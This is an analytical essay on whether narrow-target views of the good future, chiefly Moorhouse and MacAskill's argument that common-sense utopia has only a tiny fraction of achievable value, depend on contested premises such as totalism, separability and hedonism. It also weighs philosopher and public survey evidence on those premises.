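# Do narrow-target views of the good future rest on idiosyncratic standards?

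## What does it mean to call a good future a small fraction of the best?

A narrow-target view of the future holds that only a small range of the futures open to humanity would have most of the value that humanity could achieve. The view attracts attention mainly for what it implies about futures that sound excellent. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill describe one such future, which they call common-sense utopia. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, on Earth or beyond it, and all of them are wonderfully happy. They are free to do almost anything that harms nobody, and they can choose among many groups and cultures. Bargaining has replaced war, science still advances without endangering the world, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and non-biological beings suffer very little.

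Moorhouse and MacAskill think that this future could have only a small fraction of the value humanity could achieve, even if everything in the description is true. The society might be far smaller than it could have been, or its members might have settled on a mistaken idea of what makes a life go well, without anyone living there noticing. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the post that launched the series containing the essay, MacAskill compares our picture of utopia to Cockaigne, a land in medieval stories where everyone stays young and has as much food and sex as they like. A medieval peasant would probably take today's rich countries for Cockaigne, yet those countries are far from perfect. Our own picture of utopia may be just as modest. The comparison makes their view easier to entertain, but it doesn't show how far short such a future would fall, since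 a future could leave room for improvement and still have nine tenths of the achievable value.

### How gambles give a future a number

Moorhouse and MacAskill use a scale on which extinction has a value of 0 and a best feasible future has a value of 1. They define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so only about one possible future in ten thousand would be better. They use "extinction" to mean that no humans remain and no morally valuable successor replaces them. A near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90% of the value of a best feasible future, and a mostly-great future has at least 50%.

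The target can be broad even though almost any future will fall short of a one-in-ten-thousand success. If the median future were worth 0.8, for example, most futures would be mostly-great. Whether the target is narrow depends on how steeply value drops below the top. The 50% line has no special significance, since a rise from 10% to 20% is worth exactly as much as a rise from 45% to 55%.

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to define how the values of futures compare. Future X is worth twice as much as future Y if a 50–50 gamble between X and extinction is exactly as good as Y for certain. Extinction counts as zero, so the gamble is worth half as much as X. The same method assigns a value to any future that is better than extinction and no better than the best. Its value is the probability at which a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction would be exactly as good as having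 the future in question for certain.

Suppose that on some moral view the break-even chance for common-sense utopia is 80%. The gamble is then worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and so is common-sense utopia, which makes it mostly-great but not near-best. On another moral view the break-even chance might be 10%, which gives common-sense utopia a value of 0.1. Anyone who holds that view has to accept the rather startling conclusion that a 15% chance of the best feasible future, with an 85% chance of extinction, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

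Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that their conclusion "does not seem intuitively obvious to us". If it is right, they write, we should hope for a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction over a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. Forethought, the research organisation that published the essay, describes a harsher choice in its newsletter, between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble. The gamble has one chance in ten of a future as good as they come and nine chances in ten that humanity goes extinct a few hundred years from now. According to the newsletter, the writers' own intuitions strongly favour the guaranteed utopia, but they have come to think those intuitions are mistaken. Nobody alive today would die in an extinction a few hundred years away, so a reader who recoils from the gamble can't put the reaction down to fear for themselves or their children.

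On this definition, the value of a future is just the number that fits the ranking of gambles, so turning down the gamble can't be mere caution, unrelated to how good the two futures are. A moral view on which such gambles are bad therefore gives common-sense utopia a high value. This is easy to forget because in ordinary speech "a tenth as good" suggests a tenth as much happiness or a tenth as many people.

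The method also works only for moral views whose rankings are orderly enough. Moorhouse and MacAskill use the conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern laid down for expected utility theory:

- Completeness: of any two gambles, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if A is better than B and B than C, then A is better than C.
- Continuity: for any outcome that lies between a better one and a worse one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it.
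- Independence: mixing the same third possibility into two gambles never changes which of them is better.

Someone who thinks that certain futures can't be compared rejects completeness, and for that person the question of what fraction of the best a future achieves may have no answer. The conditions are compatible with rejecting consequentialism, the view that the right act is always the one with the best results. A person can rank futures in this way and still think it wrong to bring about the best one by certain means.

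Moorhouse and MacAskill sort moral views by how demanding they are. A view is fussy if, on that view, mostly-great futures are very unlikely, with a probability of, say, less than 1%. This assumes that humanity survives and that nobody tries to bring about the very best outcomes more seriously than people do today. A view is easygoing if a wide range of futures would come close to the best. They compare reaching a mostly-great future to an expedition to an uninhabited island, which is small on a fussy view. The crew may still reach a small island by navigating well, so someone with a fussy view can be hopeful about the future if they expect people to aim deliberately at what is best.

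### The standards behind the verdict

Gambles turn a ranking of futures into numbers, but the ranking itself has to come from a view about what is valuable. One source of very small fractions is totalism, the view that the value of a population is the sum of the welfare in it. Combined with the claim that gambles should be judged by their expected total welfare, totalism makes value linear in resources, so twice the resources, equally well used, are worth twice as much. A society that stays in one solar system then forfeits nearly all the value it could have had. Totalism alone doesn't imply this, because a philosopher could agree that more total welfare is always better and yet hold that each further increment matters less, with the value of the whole levelling off towards a ceiling. Moorhouse and MacAskill illustrate how far apart such views can be by giving common-sense utopia made-up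 values of 0.0001 on a view without a ceiling and 0.8 on two views with one.

Adding up welfare also requires an account of what welfare is. Derek Parfit distinguished three kinds of theory in "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best", an appendix to *Reasons and Persons* (1984). According to hedonism, how well a life goes depends only on its good and bad experiences. According to the preference-satisfaction theory (Parfit's term was desire-fulfilment), it depends on how far the person gets what they want. According to the objective-list theory, some things are good for us whether or not we want them; knowledge and friendship are common examples.

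In everyday life, the differences between these theories mostly don't matter, because money, schooling and medicine help people on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that this agreement is an accident of present circumstances, and that a civilisation able to design new kinds of minds would lose it. They imagine a future full of "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist could consider this close to the best achievable future, while an objective-list theorist could consider it a nearly total loss. If the beings instead led rich lives of friendship, striving and discovery, the hedonist might see an enormous waste of resources. So a generous, free and competent civilisation could still, on at least one of these theories, devote most of its resources to the wrong thing.

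### The charge of idiosyncrasy

Few people defend the narrow-target view in print, and several of them know each other. Moorhouse, MacAskill and the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog all work with Forethought. Bentham's Bulldog (2026) argues in *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better* that a civilisation which makes the best use of only half the resources in space may lose as much expected value as it would from a one-in-two chance of extinction. A separate defence, *"Disappointing Futures" Might Be As Important As Existential Risks*, rests on the possibility that nothing especially bad ever happens and humanity still never comes near its potential, for instance because it never leaves the solar system. The essay concludes that such a future would be nearly as bad as an existential catastrophe when compared with that potential. The defenders' small number and personal ties don't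 count against their arguments, but they help explain why an outsider might suspect that the standard is peculiar to a small circle.

Whether the suspicion is right affects how much priority to give to improving the future over ensuring survival. MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving the century, and that the future is worth 10% of the best if it does. Guaranteeing survival alone would add 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, while making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which is 36 times as much. If someone with less demanding standards valued the future at 80% of the best instead, each change would add 0.16, and working on better futures would no longer have an advantage over working on survival.

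Critics can press the charge of idiosyncrasy in three separate ways, and an answer to one of them may leave the others untouched.

On one version of the objection, the tiny fractions follow only from standards that most people reject, above all that welfare adds up without limit across the cosmos. The philosopher Kieran Setiya comes close to this objection in *The New Moral Mathematics*, his review of MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* (2022). He calls utilitarianism, the theory that we should always do what produces the most welfare overall, "a radically counterintuitive moral view". His examples are about conduct, though. He objects that a utilitarian may not give extra weight to the people they love, and must let a million people die if that would cut the probability of human extinction by 0.0001 percent. In their later essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill rank futures and leave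 open what anyone may do to bring a better one about. Setiya's examples still raise a doubt about the theory itself, because if it is this wrong about how to act, it may also be wrong about how much a galaxy is worth.

Hedonism, one of the disputed premises, has its own critics. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, a post from the effective altruism community, argues that advanced technology will probably let people produce pleasure without producing anything like a happy life, so a society set on maximising pleasure would probably be aiming at a world of little value. This objection does not make the standard for a good future easier to meet, because anyone who accepts it must rule out a vast class of pleasure-filled futures. Moorhouse and MacAskill give a similar answer to the charge about premises. They think that most plausible moral views turn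 out to be fussy, each for its own reasons.

Someone could accept every premise about value and still think that a fraction of the best is a bad way to describe a future. Moorhouse himself concedes in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that the framing may have a "missing mood". A future described as one hundred-thousandth as good as the best sounds barren or neutral, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good that people have enjoyed so far. Moorhouse takes this as a warning about tone and still accepts the fraction. A critic would go further and deny that we should judge how good a future is by its distance from the best.

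A questioner in the same thread, whom Moorhouse addresses as Rafael, leans towards total hedonistic utilitarianism and accepts that near-best futures are a narrow target. But Rafael asks why anyone should aim for a target they will probably miss when they could make steady improvements from where they are, and cites Gerald Gaus's *The Tyranny of the Ideal*, which describes cases where the nearest good arrangement and the best one lie in opposite directions. Someone could share this doubt about using the best future as a guide and still accept every fraction that Moorhouse and MacAskill put forward.

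**The judges lack standing.** The objection is that a theorist has no right to mark down common-sense utopia when its people are free and happy and many of us would gladly choose their world. Moorhouse and MacAskill invite this objection when they say that they are looking for mistakes that could spoil even a world everyone approves of. It is easier to find as a general unease than as a worked-out argument from a named critic. MacAskill himself voices some of this unease, writing that thinking about better futures can seem "creepily Utopian" and recalling how much harm the utopian movements of the twentieth century did.

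MacAskill replies partly by narrowing the claim to "cosmic ethics", meaning what is best for the long-term future, and he asks us to presume that we know next to nothing about what the best feasible futures would be like. He would rather aim for what he calls viatopia, a state of society in which the risk of catastrophe is very low, many moral outlooks can flourish and many futures remain open. This partly eases the fear that philosophers will impose a blueprint. It does less to answer the original question, because on his account the free and contented people of common-sense utopia could still be living in a world that lost most of its possible value. MacAskill also tells readers who dislike talk of a "correct" ethics that they can replace it with what they themselves would think after ideal reflection, with full information, no errors of reasoning and ample time. The verdict then depends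 on a possibly false prediction about where people's own thinking would lead them, rather than on a theorist's authority.

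## Why do total, linear views judge ordinary flourishing so harshly?

The tiny fractions come from an assumption about how the parts of a future combine, which philosophers call separability. Suppose a civilisation settles two galaxies so far apart that nothing in one affects the other. Under separability, the lives in each galaxy add the same amount of value whatever happens in the other, so the value of the whole is the sum of the two amounts. Two similar galaxies with equally good lives are then worth twice as much as one, and a billion are worth a billion times as much, which makes value linear in resources.

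In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) call a ranking of populations separable if, for any populations X and Y and any third population Z that would exist either way, X together with Z is better than Y together with Z exactly when X is better than Y. All additive views are separable. They value a population by summing f(w) over its members, where w is a person's welfare and f is a fixed rule for turning welfare into value. Totalism uses the simplest rule, f(w) = w.

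In one of their examples, ten billion people have a welfare of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or create new people with a welfare of 1.5. On the total view, creating people is better if there are more than about 6.7 billion newcomers. On the average view, raising everyone to 2 is always better, because the newcomers can never bring the average above 1.5. The average view isn't separable, because a newcomer at 1.5 improves a world where everyone else is at 1 and worsens a world where everyone else is at 2, though her own life is the same in both. Many people find that odd, which is a large part of separability's appeal.

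This definition covers futures that are certain, but the fractions in the narrow-target view come from gambles. Two people could rank every certain future by total welfare and still disagree about which gambles are better. The argument for linearity therefore needs the stronger claim that each galaxy adds its own fixed amount on the scale that gambles define.

### Twenty billion galaxies

The expansion of space limits how much any civilisation could ever use. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, distinguishes the affectable universe, which we could still influence, from the observable universe. About 95% of the galaxies visible today are permanently out of reach, which leaves around 20 billion. Gott, Jurić, Schlegel and colleagues (2005), in *A Map of the Universe*, reached a roughly similar estimate, calculating that our radio signals will only ever pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, or some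 3% of those in the observable universe.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that a society that fills the Milky Way and goes no further would have only one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future, even if it were ideal in every respect. They assume that nobody else would put the other galaxies to extremely good use. The exact number of galaxies hardly matters, since with a tenth as many the society would still have only one two-billionth of that value.

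Common-sense utopia does far worse, because it stays in one solar system. Even if its people made the best possible use of their star, they would achieve about one part in 2 × 10²¹ of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill give it a made-up figure of 0.0001 on a view that puts no ceiling on value, which is many orders of magnitude higher.

Total, linear views count the welfare of people who never come to exist as missing value, so they can judge a society harshly without finding any fault in how its members live. Its members could be free of illness, injustice and regret, with no reason to notice a loss, and the society would still achieve the same small fraction of the possible value. For a totalist, doubling the welfare of everyone in a one-galaxy society is worth exactly as much as settling a second galaxy with the same population and welfare as the first, and either improvement would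 leave nearly all the achievable value missing.

Doubling a civilisation's resources might not exactly double what it could achieve. In the collected edition of *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions that gains from specialisation and trade could make a larger civilisation more productive per star, though he assumes that such effects level out at very large scales. He also suggests that classical utilitarians might aim to maximise the chance of producing infinite value. They would try the most promising methods first, so each further galaxy would help less than the one before. Value would then no longer be linear in resources in practice, but the target would hardly get broader, because society would have to organise itself around a very unusual project.

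### When scale is not enough

Suppose people settle all 20 billion reachable galaxies. On a linear view, the value of their future is s × e, where s is the share of reachable resources they use and e is their average efficiency. An efficiency of 1 means they get as much value per unit of resources as the best possible use would give. If they use every galaxy at 30% efficiency, their future is worth 1 × 0.3 = 0.3. That is as much value as 6 billion Milky Ways used perfectly, but it is below the 50% needed for a mostly-great future. There are no more galaxies to settle, so they can reach 50% only by using the ones they have more efficiently. If they perfected some and left the rest at 30%, they would have to perfect about 5.7 billion.

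The two steps of the argument don't depend equally on strict linearity. If value rose with the square root of well-used resources instead, a fairly mild departure from linearity, the 30% future, in which a wasteful civilisation spreads everywhere, would be worth √0.3, or about 0.55, and would count as mostly-great. A contented civilisation that stayed in the Milky Way would be worth only about 0.000007, even if the galaxy were perfect. That is some 140,000 times more than on the linear view, but still next to nothing. MacAskill sets such views aside because they give up separability and still imply that a tiny chance of enormous value is better than a guaranteed very good future.

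Even thirty percent may be optimistic. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that value per unit of resources has a fat-tailed distribution, in which a few cases lie far above the typical one, as with wealth. If each parcel of resources counts independently, some arrangement of matter must yield the most value per unit, and the best future contains as many copies of it as possible. Nobody knows what this arrangement is, but they suggest it might be a planet that lasts for an epoch or a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. Because future beings could use matter in so many ways, Moorhouse and MacAskill find it very plausible that only a small fraction of those uses would be even half as efficient as the best.

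In a note, MacAskill adds that the vast majority of possible uses have essentially no value. That is surely true, since most possible arrangements of matter are lifeless. But the argument depends on which uses a civilisation is likely to choose, and people who care about happiness or friendship don't choose at random.

Part of the evidence is an analogy with wealth, city sizes and scientific citations, which follow fat-tailed distributions, and with health programmes, some of which do far more good per dollar than others. But a society that knew which programmes were best could fund those, so the spread among today's programmes is weak evidence of what a well-informed civilisation would do. Moorhouse and MacAskill also quote Bertrand Russell and Dostoevsky on intense experiences, though they suspect both men were exaggerating. Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of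 his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss that came with his epilepsy worth ten years of life.

The most direct evidence they cite is a small survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023) proposes that the most intense human pleasures and pains are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 the researchers recruited people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and kept 97 responses after discarding 13 that seemed to come from bots or people who weren't trying. Respondents named their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains, and estimated how many times as intense the first in each pair was as the second. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain.

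Between six and seven doublings make a factor of 100, so if similar steps continued down the scale, human experience would span the proposed range. That assumption is doubtful, because in a fat-tailed distribution the largest jump is likely to come at the top, between the two most extreme cases. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also ran simulations, in which a fat-tailed distribution matched the answers better than a bell curve, though they compared only these two shapes.

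The respondents' scores on a scale from 0 to 10 imply a much smaller gap. Their median scores for the two greatest pleasures were 9.6 and 8.5, a ratio of about 1.13. Of the 64 people whose answers on pleasure allowed the comparison, 88% described a larger ratio in words than their scores implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences together at the top of a scale. The same pattern would appear if people exaggerated when asked for a ratio, and the researchers acknowledge that some respondents may have done so or struggled with the numbers.

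The present argument concerns value per unit of resources, which this survey would not measure even if it were flawless. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy discuss an evolutionary objection that assumes more intense sensations use more energy. If energy use rose in proportion to intensity, a very intense pleasure would be no more efficient than several mild ones. The range of human feeling also doesn't show what very different minds could experience. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the upper limit for such minds could be vastly higher, which is possible, but no survey of human memories can confirm it.

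They also argue, without relying on a survey, that someone who is merely unsure whether the distribution is fat-tailed should have an expected distribution that is fat-tailed. Suppose there is an even chance that the best use of resources is 2 times or 1,000 times as good as a typical one. The best use is then 501 times as good in expectation, so it is well worth looking for. But there is still an even chance that a typical use has half the value of the best, and in that case a civilisation could reach 50% without trying. The argument gives a reason to take the fat tail seriously when deciding what to do, but a much weaker reason to believe that the target is narrow.

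The definition of a best feasible future also limits how much an exotic use of resources can matter. If fewer than one future in ten thousand would contain the sugar-cube computers, they don't affect the benchmark. A commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, points out that on a sufficiently extreme view, most of the possible value would lie in that last 0.01% of futures, and values on the scale could go far above 1.

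### Hedonism is a separate commitment

Critics often treat totalism and hedonism as one view because classical utilitarians accept both. Totalism is about how to combine different people's welfare, while hedonism is about what welfare consists in. Suppose a typical life scores 4 for happiness, 3 for friendship and 3 for knowledge. A hedonist counts it as 4, while someone with an objective list might count it as 10. If both are totalists, they will value 20 billion galaxies full of such lives 20 billion times as much as one, so rejecting hedonism doesn't change the tiny fraction of that value they assign to a society confined to the Milky Way.

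The same is true of two other additive views that Tarsney and Thomas describe. Prioritarians give more weight to a gain for someone badly off than to an equal gain for someone well off. On critical-level views, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds some threshold. Both views change how much each life contributes, but twice as many lives of the same quality still contribute twice as much.

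An objective list avoids the result only if it includes goods that don't belong to individual lives. For example, if it matters only that humanity discovers a theorem, rediscovering it in a second galaxy adds nothing. The second step of the argument depends more on the theory of welfare, because the most efficient way to produce bliss is probably a poor way to produce friendship. A totalist who gives up hedonism therefore has a different target, but no obvious reason to expect it to be easier to hit.

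Replacing totalism with the average view helps less when there are many beings our choices don't affect. A hedonist who cares about average happiness, and considers only human civilisation, could think a blissful Milky Way exactly as good as a blissful universe. But Tarsney and Thomas prove that the average view behaves more and more like an additive one as the number of unaffected beings grows. Suppose N such beings have an average welfare of c, and we add n people with a welfare of w. The average rises by n(w − c)/(N + n). When N is much larger than n, doubling n barely changes the denominator, so adding twice as many people does almost exactly twice as much good.

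How large the unaffected population N must be depends on the choice. Tarsney and Thomas argue that past people and animals far outnumber the present human population. For the average view to be linear across 20 billion galaxies, the unaffected population would have to outnumber everyone who could live in them, which would probably require a great many aliens elsewhere.

### A certain utopia against a long shot

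On a linear view, even a tiny chance of the best future can be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Forethought compares that guarantee with a 10% chance of the best future. If the best future is worth 1, the gamble is worth 0.1 and the guarantee at most 5 × 10⁻²². Moorhouse and MacAskill then cut the chance of success to 0.001%. The gamble is now worth 0.00001, which is still about 20 million billion times as much as the guarantee. Even one chance in a billion billion would be enough to make the gamble better. They concede that linear views "can seem fanatical" and treat such cases as a reason to consider views on which value has an upper limit.

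The 10% gamble is more informative than the 0.001% gamble. Someone could respond to the 0.001% gamble by saying that very small chances should count for nothing. This gives up the continuity condition, and with it the guarantee that every future has a definite fraction, but it doesn't require giving up the separability of certain futures. A 10% chance is far too large to ignore, so anyone who prefers the certain utopia to that gamble needs another explanation.

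A linear view doesn't require anyone to take these gambles, but MacAskill grants that the valuation itself seems wrong, regardless of what people are allowed to do.

The defenders mainly reply that intuition is unreliable here. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare our picture of utopia to the hedonic treadmill, on which people expect some improvement to make their lives nearly perfect, get it, and then want more. If we got used to common-sense utopia, we might see plenty of room for improvement too. They add that judgements about the far future are especially prone to bias because neither experience nor theory constrains them much.

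The hedonic treadmill is weaker evidence than these views need. Someone who grows used to utopia and finds it wanting learns that its value is below 1, but it could still be 0.8. And no one who adapts in this way starts to want additional galaxies full of strangers.

A better explanation is that people don't grasp large numbers. MacAskill cites evidence that the amount people will pay for charitable programmes often responds weakly to scale, though he doesn't rest the argument on it. We could test this explanation by asking someone what chance of a perfect one-galaxy civilisation they would accept in place of the certain utopia, and then asking again about 20 billion galaxies. If the two answers are the same, the person is giving the extra galaxies no weight. They may have failed to grasp the number, or they may believe on reflection that more of the same adds almost nothing beyond some point.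 We can't tell which from the answers alone.

Using smaller numbers helps to separate these possibilities. One such choice is between a guaranteed town of 1,000 happy people and a gamble with a 10% chance of 20,000 equally happy people and a 90% chance of nobody. The gamble has twice the expected total welfare, and anyone can picture 20,000 people. Readers who now prefer the gamble have some reason to blame their earlier reaction on the size of the numbers. But that mistake can't explain why others still prefer the guaranteed town. They care more about there being some people than about there being more, so if value is measured by preferences between gambles, additional people add less value than the first ones.

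A general distrust of intuitions about vast scales also weakens the case for the linear view. Our confidence that a life's value doesn't depend on how many others exist comes from ordinary cases, and applying it to 20 billion galaxies goes just as far beyond our experience. In the discussion below *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a commenter proposes multiplying average welfare by a function of population size that rises more and more slowly. One objection in the reply is that this violates separability. It does, but a reader who prefers the certain utopia already has a reason to doubt that separability holds at such scales.

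## How many philosophers and members of the public accept these premises?

Calling a standard idiosyncratic is partly a claim that few people share it, and surveys can test some of that claim. Survey results are easy to misread, because rejecting hedonism, rejecting totalism and being easygoing about the future all look like disagreement with the narrow-target view.

Someone can hold one of these opinions without being committed to the others. Someone who cares about average happiness, for example, rejects totalism but might suspect that the average in common-sense utopia is a tenth of what it could be. So even if most people turn out to reject hedonism or totalism, we still have to find out how many of them are easygoing.

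### Philosophers on welfare

Bourget and Chalmers (2023) ran the PhilPapers Survey online in late 2020 and report the results in *Philosophers on Philosophy*. They invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 professional philosophers (23%) completed it. The invitations went to faculty members in six English-speaking countries and, elsewhere, only to philosophers who publish in English. More than half of the respondents worked in the United States, and about 80% described their tradition as analytic.

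On well-being, 53.2% accepted or leaned towards an objective-list theory, 18.6% towards desire satisfaction and 12.7% towards "hedonism/experientialism", while 20.1% gave some other answer. The figures add up to more than 100% because people could endorse more than one theory. About 970 philosophers answered this question. Bourget and Chalmers put it to a random sixth of the participants, and the rest had volunteered for extra questions, so the sample may lean towards people who like answering surveys.

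They also asked whether people would enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would give you any experiences you liked while cutting you off from the real world. Only 13.3% would enter and 76.9% would not. This is weaker evidence about welfare, because a hedonist with young children might stay out for their sake. Still, the share who would enter is close to the share who favour hedonism.

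Totalism produces the tiny fractions with or without hedonism, so the narrow-target view need not depend on hedonism, which about one philosopher in eight favours. We also can't infer from the popularity of objective lists how demanding the lists are. One philosopher might think that common-sense utopia already contains nearly everything on the list, while another might think that we have yet to discover half of what belongs there.

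Bourget and Chalmers think it is unclear whether philosophy tends to converge on the truth, so they don't offer their percentages as a guide to it. How much less confident we should be in a view because only a minority holds it is a separate question.

### Philosophers on adding up lives

None of the survey's 100 questions was about population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes, so we can't use it to work out how many philosophers are totalists. On the closest question, which was about normative ethics, 37.0% accepted or leaned towards virtue ethics, 32.1% towards deontology (which bases right action on duties and constraints) and 30.6% towards consequentialism. 21.4% chose only consequentialism.

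These figures do not show how many people share the disputed standard. A deontologist can believe that two happy galaxies are twice as good as one and still refuse to break a promise, even if breaking it would bring about the second. Consequentialists can also reject the standard, for example by ranking populations by their average welfare or by limiting the total value that additional people can add.

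Philosophers have argued about totalism mostly through a case that Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons*. Imagine ten billion or more people who all live extremely well. According to what he called the repugnant conclusion, some far larger population would be better if nothing else differed, even though its members have lives that are "barely worth living". Totalism implies this conclusion. If each of the ten billion has a welfare of 100, their total is one trillion. If a life barely worth living has a welfare of 1, any population of more than a trillion such lives has a larger total, so a totalist must judge it better.

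The conclusion also matters for judgements about the long-term future. If lives barely worth living produced the most welfare per unit of resources, then for a totalist the best feasible future would consist of as many of them as possible, and common-sense utopia would fall short partly because its people were too well off. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that the most efficient use of resources would be something far more intense, but totalism itself doesn't guarantee this.

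Many philosophers have treated the repugnant conclusion as enough to refute any theory that implies it. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) argues that a theory of population ethics can be adequate even if it implies the conclusion. Its 29 signatories agree on this but disagree about the conclusion itself. Some think it true, some are undecided or think it would hardly matter, and some doubt that it makes sense.

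Their agreement makes it hard to dismiss totalism as a view that no serious specialist would consider. It is much weaker evidence of how common totalism is, because a philosopher can sign such a statement while rejecting totalism for other reasons. The signatories also aren't a random sample. They include MacAskill, Toby Ord and Christian Tarsney, the latter two of whom have done work on the size of the universe and on additive views that bears on MacAskill's argument.

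Some views that reject the repugnant conclusion still imply tiny fractions of the possible value. On a critical-level view with a threshold of 10, each life with a welfare of 1 makes the world worse, so a trillion such lives are worse than ten billion excellent ones. But value on this view is still linear in resources, which implies much the same tiny fractions. Even if a future survey found that 80% of philosophers rejected the repugnant conclusion, we therefore couldn't infer that 80% rejected the view that value is linear in resources.

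### The public on larger populations

There is more direct evidence about members of the public. *Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports nine online experiments with 5,776 participants, all in the United States. The experiments described populations only by their size and how happy or unhappy their members were. The results therefore concern how people combine the welfare of individuals, and don't show whether people think there is more to welfare than happiness.

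In one experiment, 789 people compared pairs of civilisations that would last for millions of years, one of them ten times as large as the other. Everyone in both had the same level of happiness. The researchers stipulated several Earth-like planets and no overpopulation or shortage of resources, and excluded participants who didn't accept this. One group judged happy civilisations and another judged unhappy ones. Both groups then judged civilisations whose people had neutral lives, neither good nor bad overall. The table gives the average ratings, where 1 is a strong preference for the smaller civilisation, 4 is no preference and 7 is a strong preference for the larger.

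| Lives in both civilisations | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Neutral | 4.65 | 3.98 | 3.48 |
| Unhappy | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

In the first pair, participants preferred a happy civilisation of ten thousand people to one of a thousand, but by the last pair they slightly preferred one billion people to ten billion. A totalist should prefer the larger civilisation every time, and the gain from choosing it is a million times greater in the last pair than in the first. When the researchers asked for the ideal size of a happy civilisation, the median answer was 1.5 million. By that standard, common-sense utopia's population of a hundred billion is far too large, although the instructions left open whether other civilisations existed too.

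Between the first pair and the last, the rating drops by 1.41 points for happy lives and almost as much, 1.17 points, for neutral ones. Most of the decline for happy lives may therefore come from a dislike of very large societies, whatever the lives in them are like, rather than from a belief that additional happy lives add less and less value. Several participants mentioned overcrowding, despite having accepted that there wouldn't be any. The comparison is rough, because the neutral ratings come from both groups.

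Another experiment comes closer to testing separability, which implies that an extra happy person adds as much value to a populated world as to an empty one. Caviola and colleagues asked some people how much better an empty world would become if it gained one extremely happy person, and asked others the same about a world of ten billion people with neutral lives. On a scale where 4 means no change and 7 means much better, the average answer was 5.64 for the empty world and 4.74 for the populated one.

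Participants may have judged the improvement in proportion to the world's existing population, so one more person among ten billion seemed a small change. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people were considering average happiness, which rises to the newcomer's level in an empty world and barely changes in a full one. On either explanation, people weren't answering as totalists would. But they did agree with totalists that creating a happy person improves the world, which many philosophers deny.

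When one population has higher average happiness and another has higher total happiness, people give weight to both. In a further experiment, 213 participants compared 1,000 people at the top of a happiness scale, +100, with larger populations that were less happy. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the thousand at +100, were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at +70, and preferred the thousand when the 100,000 were at +50. Raising the number at +50 from 100,000 to a billion made little difference, even though the billion have 500,000 times as much total happiness as the thousand.

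A high critical level doesn't explain this well. If people thought that lives at +50 made the world worse, a billion of them should have seemed far worse than 100,000, but they didn't. The answers fit better with the idea that, beyond some point, more people can't make up for a lower quality of life. Caviola and colleagues think most people would also reject the repugnant conclusion. That seems likely, but none of their experiments included lives barely worth living in the enormous numbers Parfit had in mind.

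Some participants were told to follow their gut reaction and others to think long and hard. The second group gave more weight to the total, and their average rating for the billion people at +50 was 3.55, compared with 2.91 for the first group. Both groups still leaned towards the thousand, since both ratings are below the midpoint of 4. Telling people to think hard about five questions in an online survey falls far short of idealized reflection.

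Caviola and colleagues also estimate how many people are strict totalists. They described 1,000 people at +100 and asked 237 participants whether it would be better if another 1,000 existed far away, at +10, +50 or +90. Another 245 participants answered the same question about unhappy populations. Across both versions, between 7% and 16% chose the totalist end of the scale, and between 17% and 40% chose the end that fits caring only about the average.

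These percentages probably understate how many people agree with totalism about such cases. The end of the scale meant that one civilisation was "much better", but adding 1,000 people at +10 raises total happiness by only a tenth, so a totalist could reasonably have chosen a milder answer. The share choosing the totalist end was lowest when the additional people were at ±10, where the totals differ least, and highest at ±90. Few people seem to follow totalism consistently, but we don't have a reliable figure for how few.

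### Whether people were just bad at the arithmetic

A defender of the linear view could answer that these participants didn't understand the numbers. Some evidence supports this. In the experiment with a billion people at +50, the researchers excluded 159 of their 622 recruits for misreading the zero point of the scale, which stood for a life that feels neither good nor bad. In another experiment, participants compared, for instance, 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40. Both populations have a total of 240,000, but only 35% of those who judged happy populations worked this out.

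However, confusion doesn't seem to explain these preferences. Most participants favoured the smaller, happier population, and the pattern was the same among those who answered every question about averages and totals correctly. The ratings of unhappy civilisations also suggest that people aren't indifferent to large numbers. When the choice was between one billion and ten billion people, the rating for unhappy lives was 1.16 points below the rating for neutral ones, while the rating for happy lives was only 0.23 points above it. If participants couldn't grasp the difference between one billion and ten billion, it shouldn't matter so much more to them when the lives are miserable.

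The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* compares this pattern with some philosophers' views that the scale of suffering matters more than the scale of happiness. The center is an advocacy group with an interest in the comparison. If the comparison is right, the public doesn't depart from totalism simply because people fail to account for scale.

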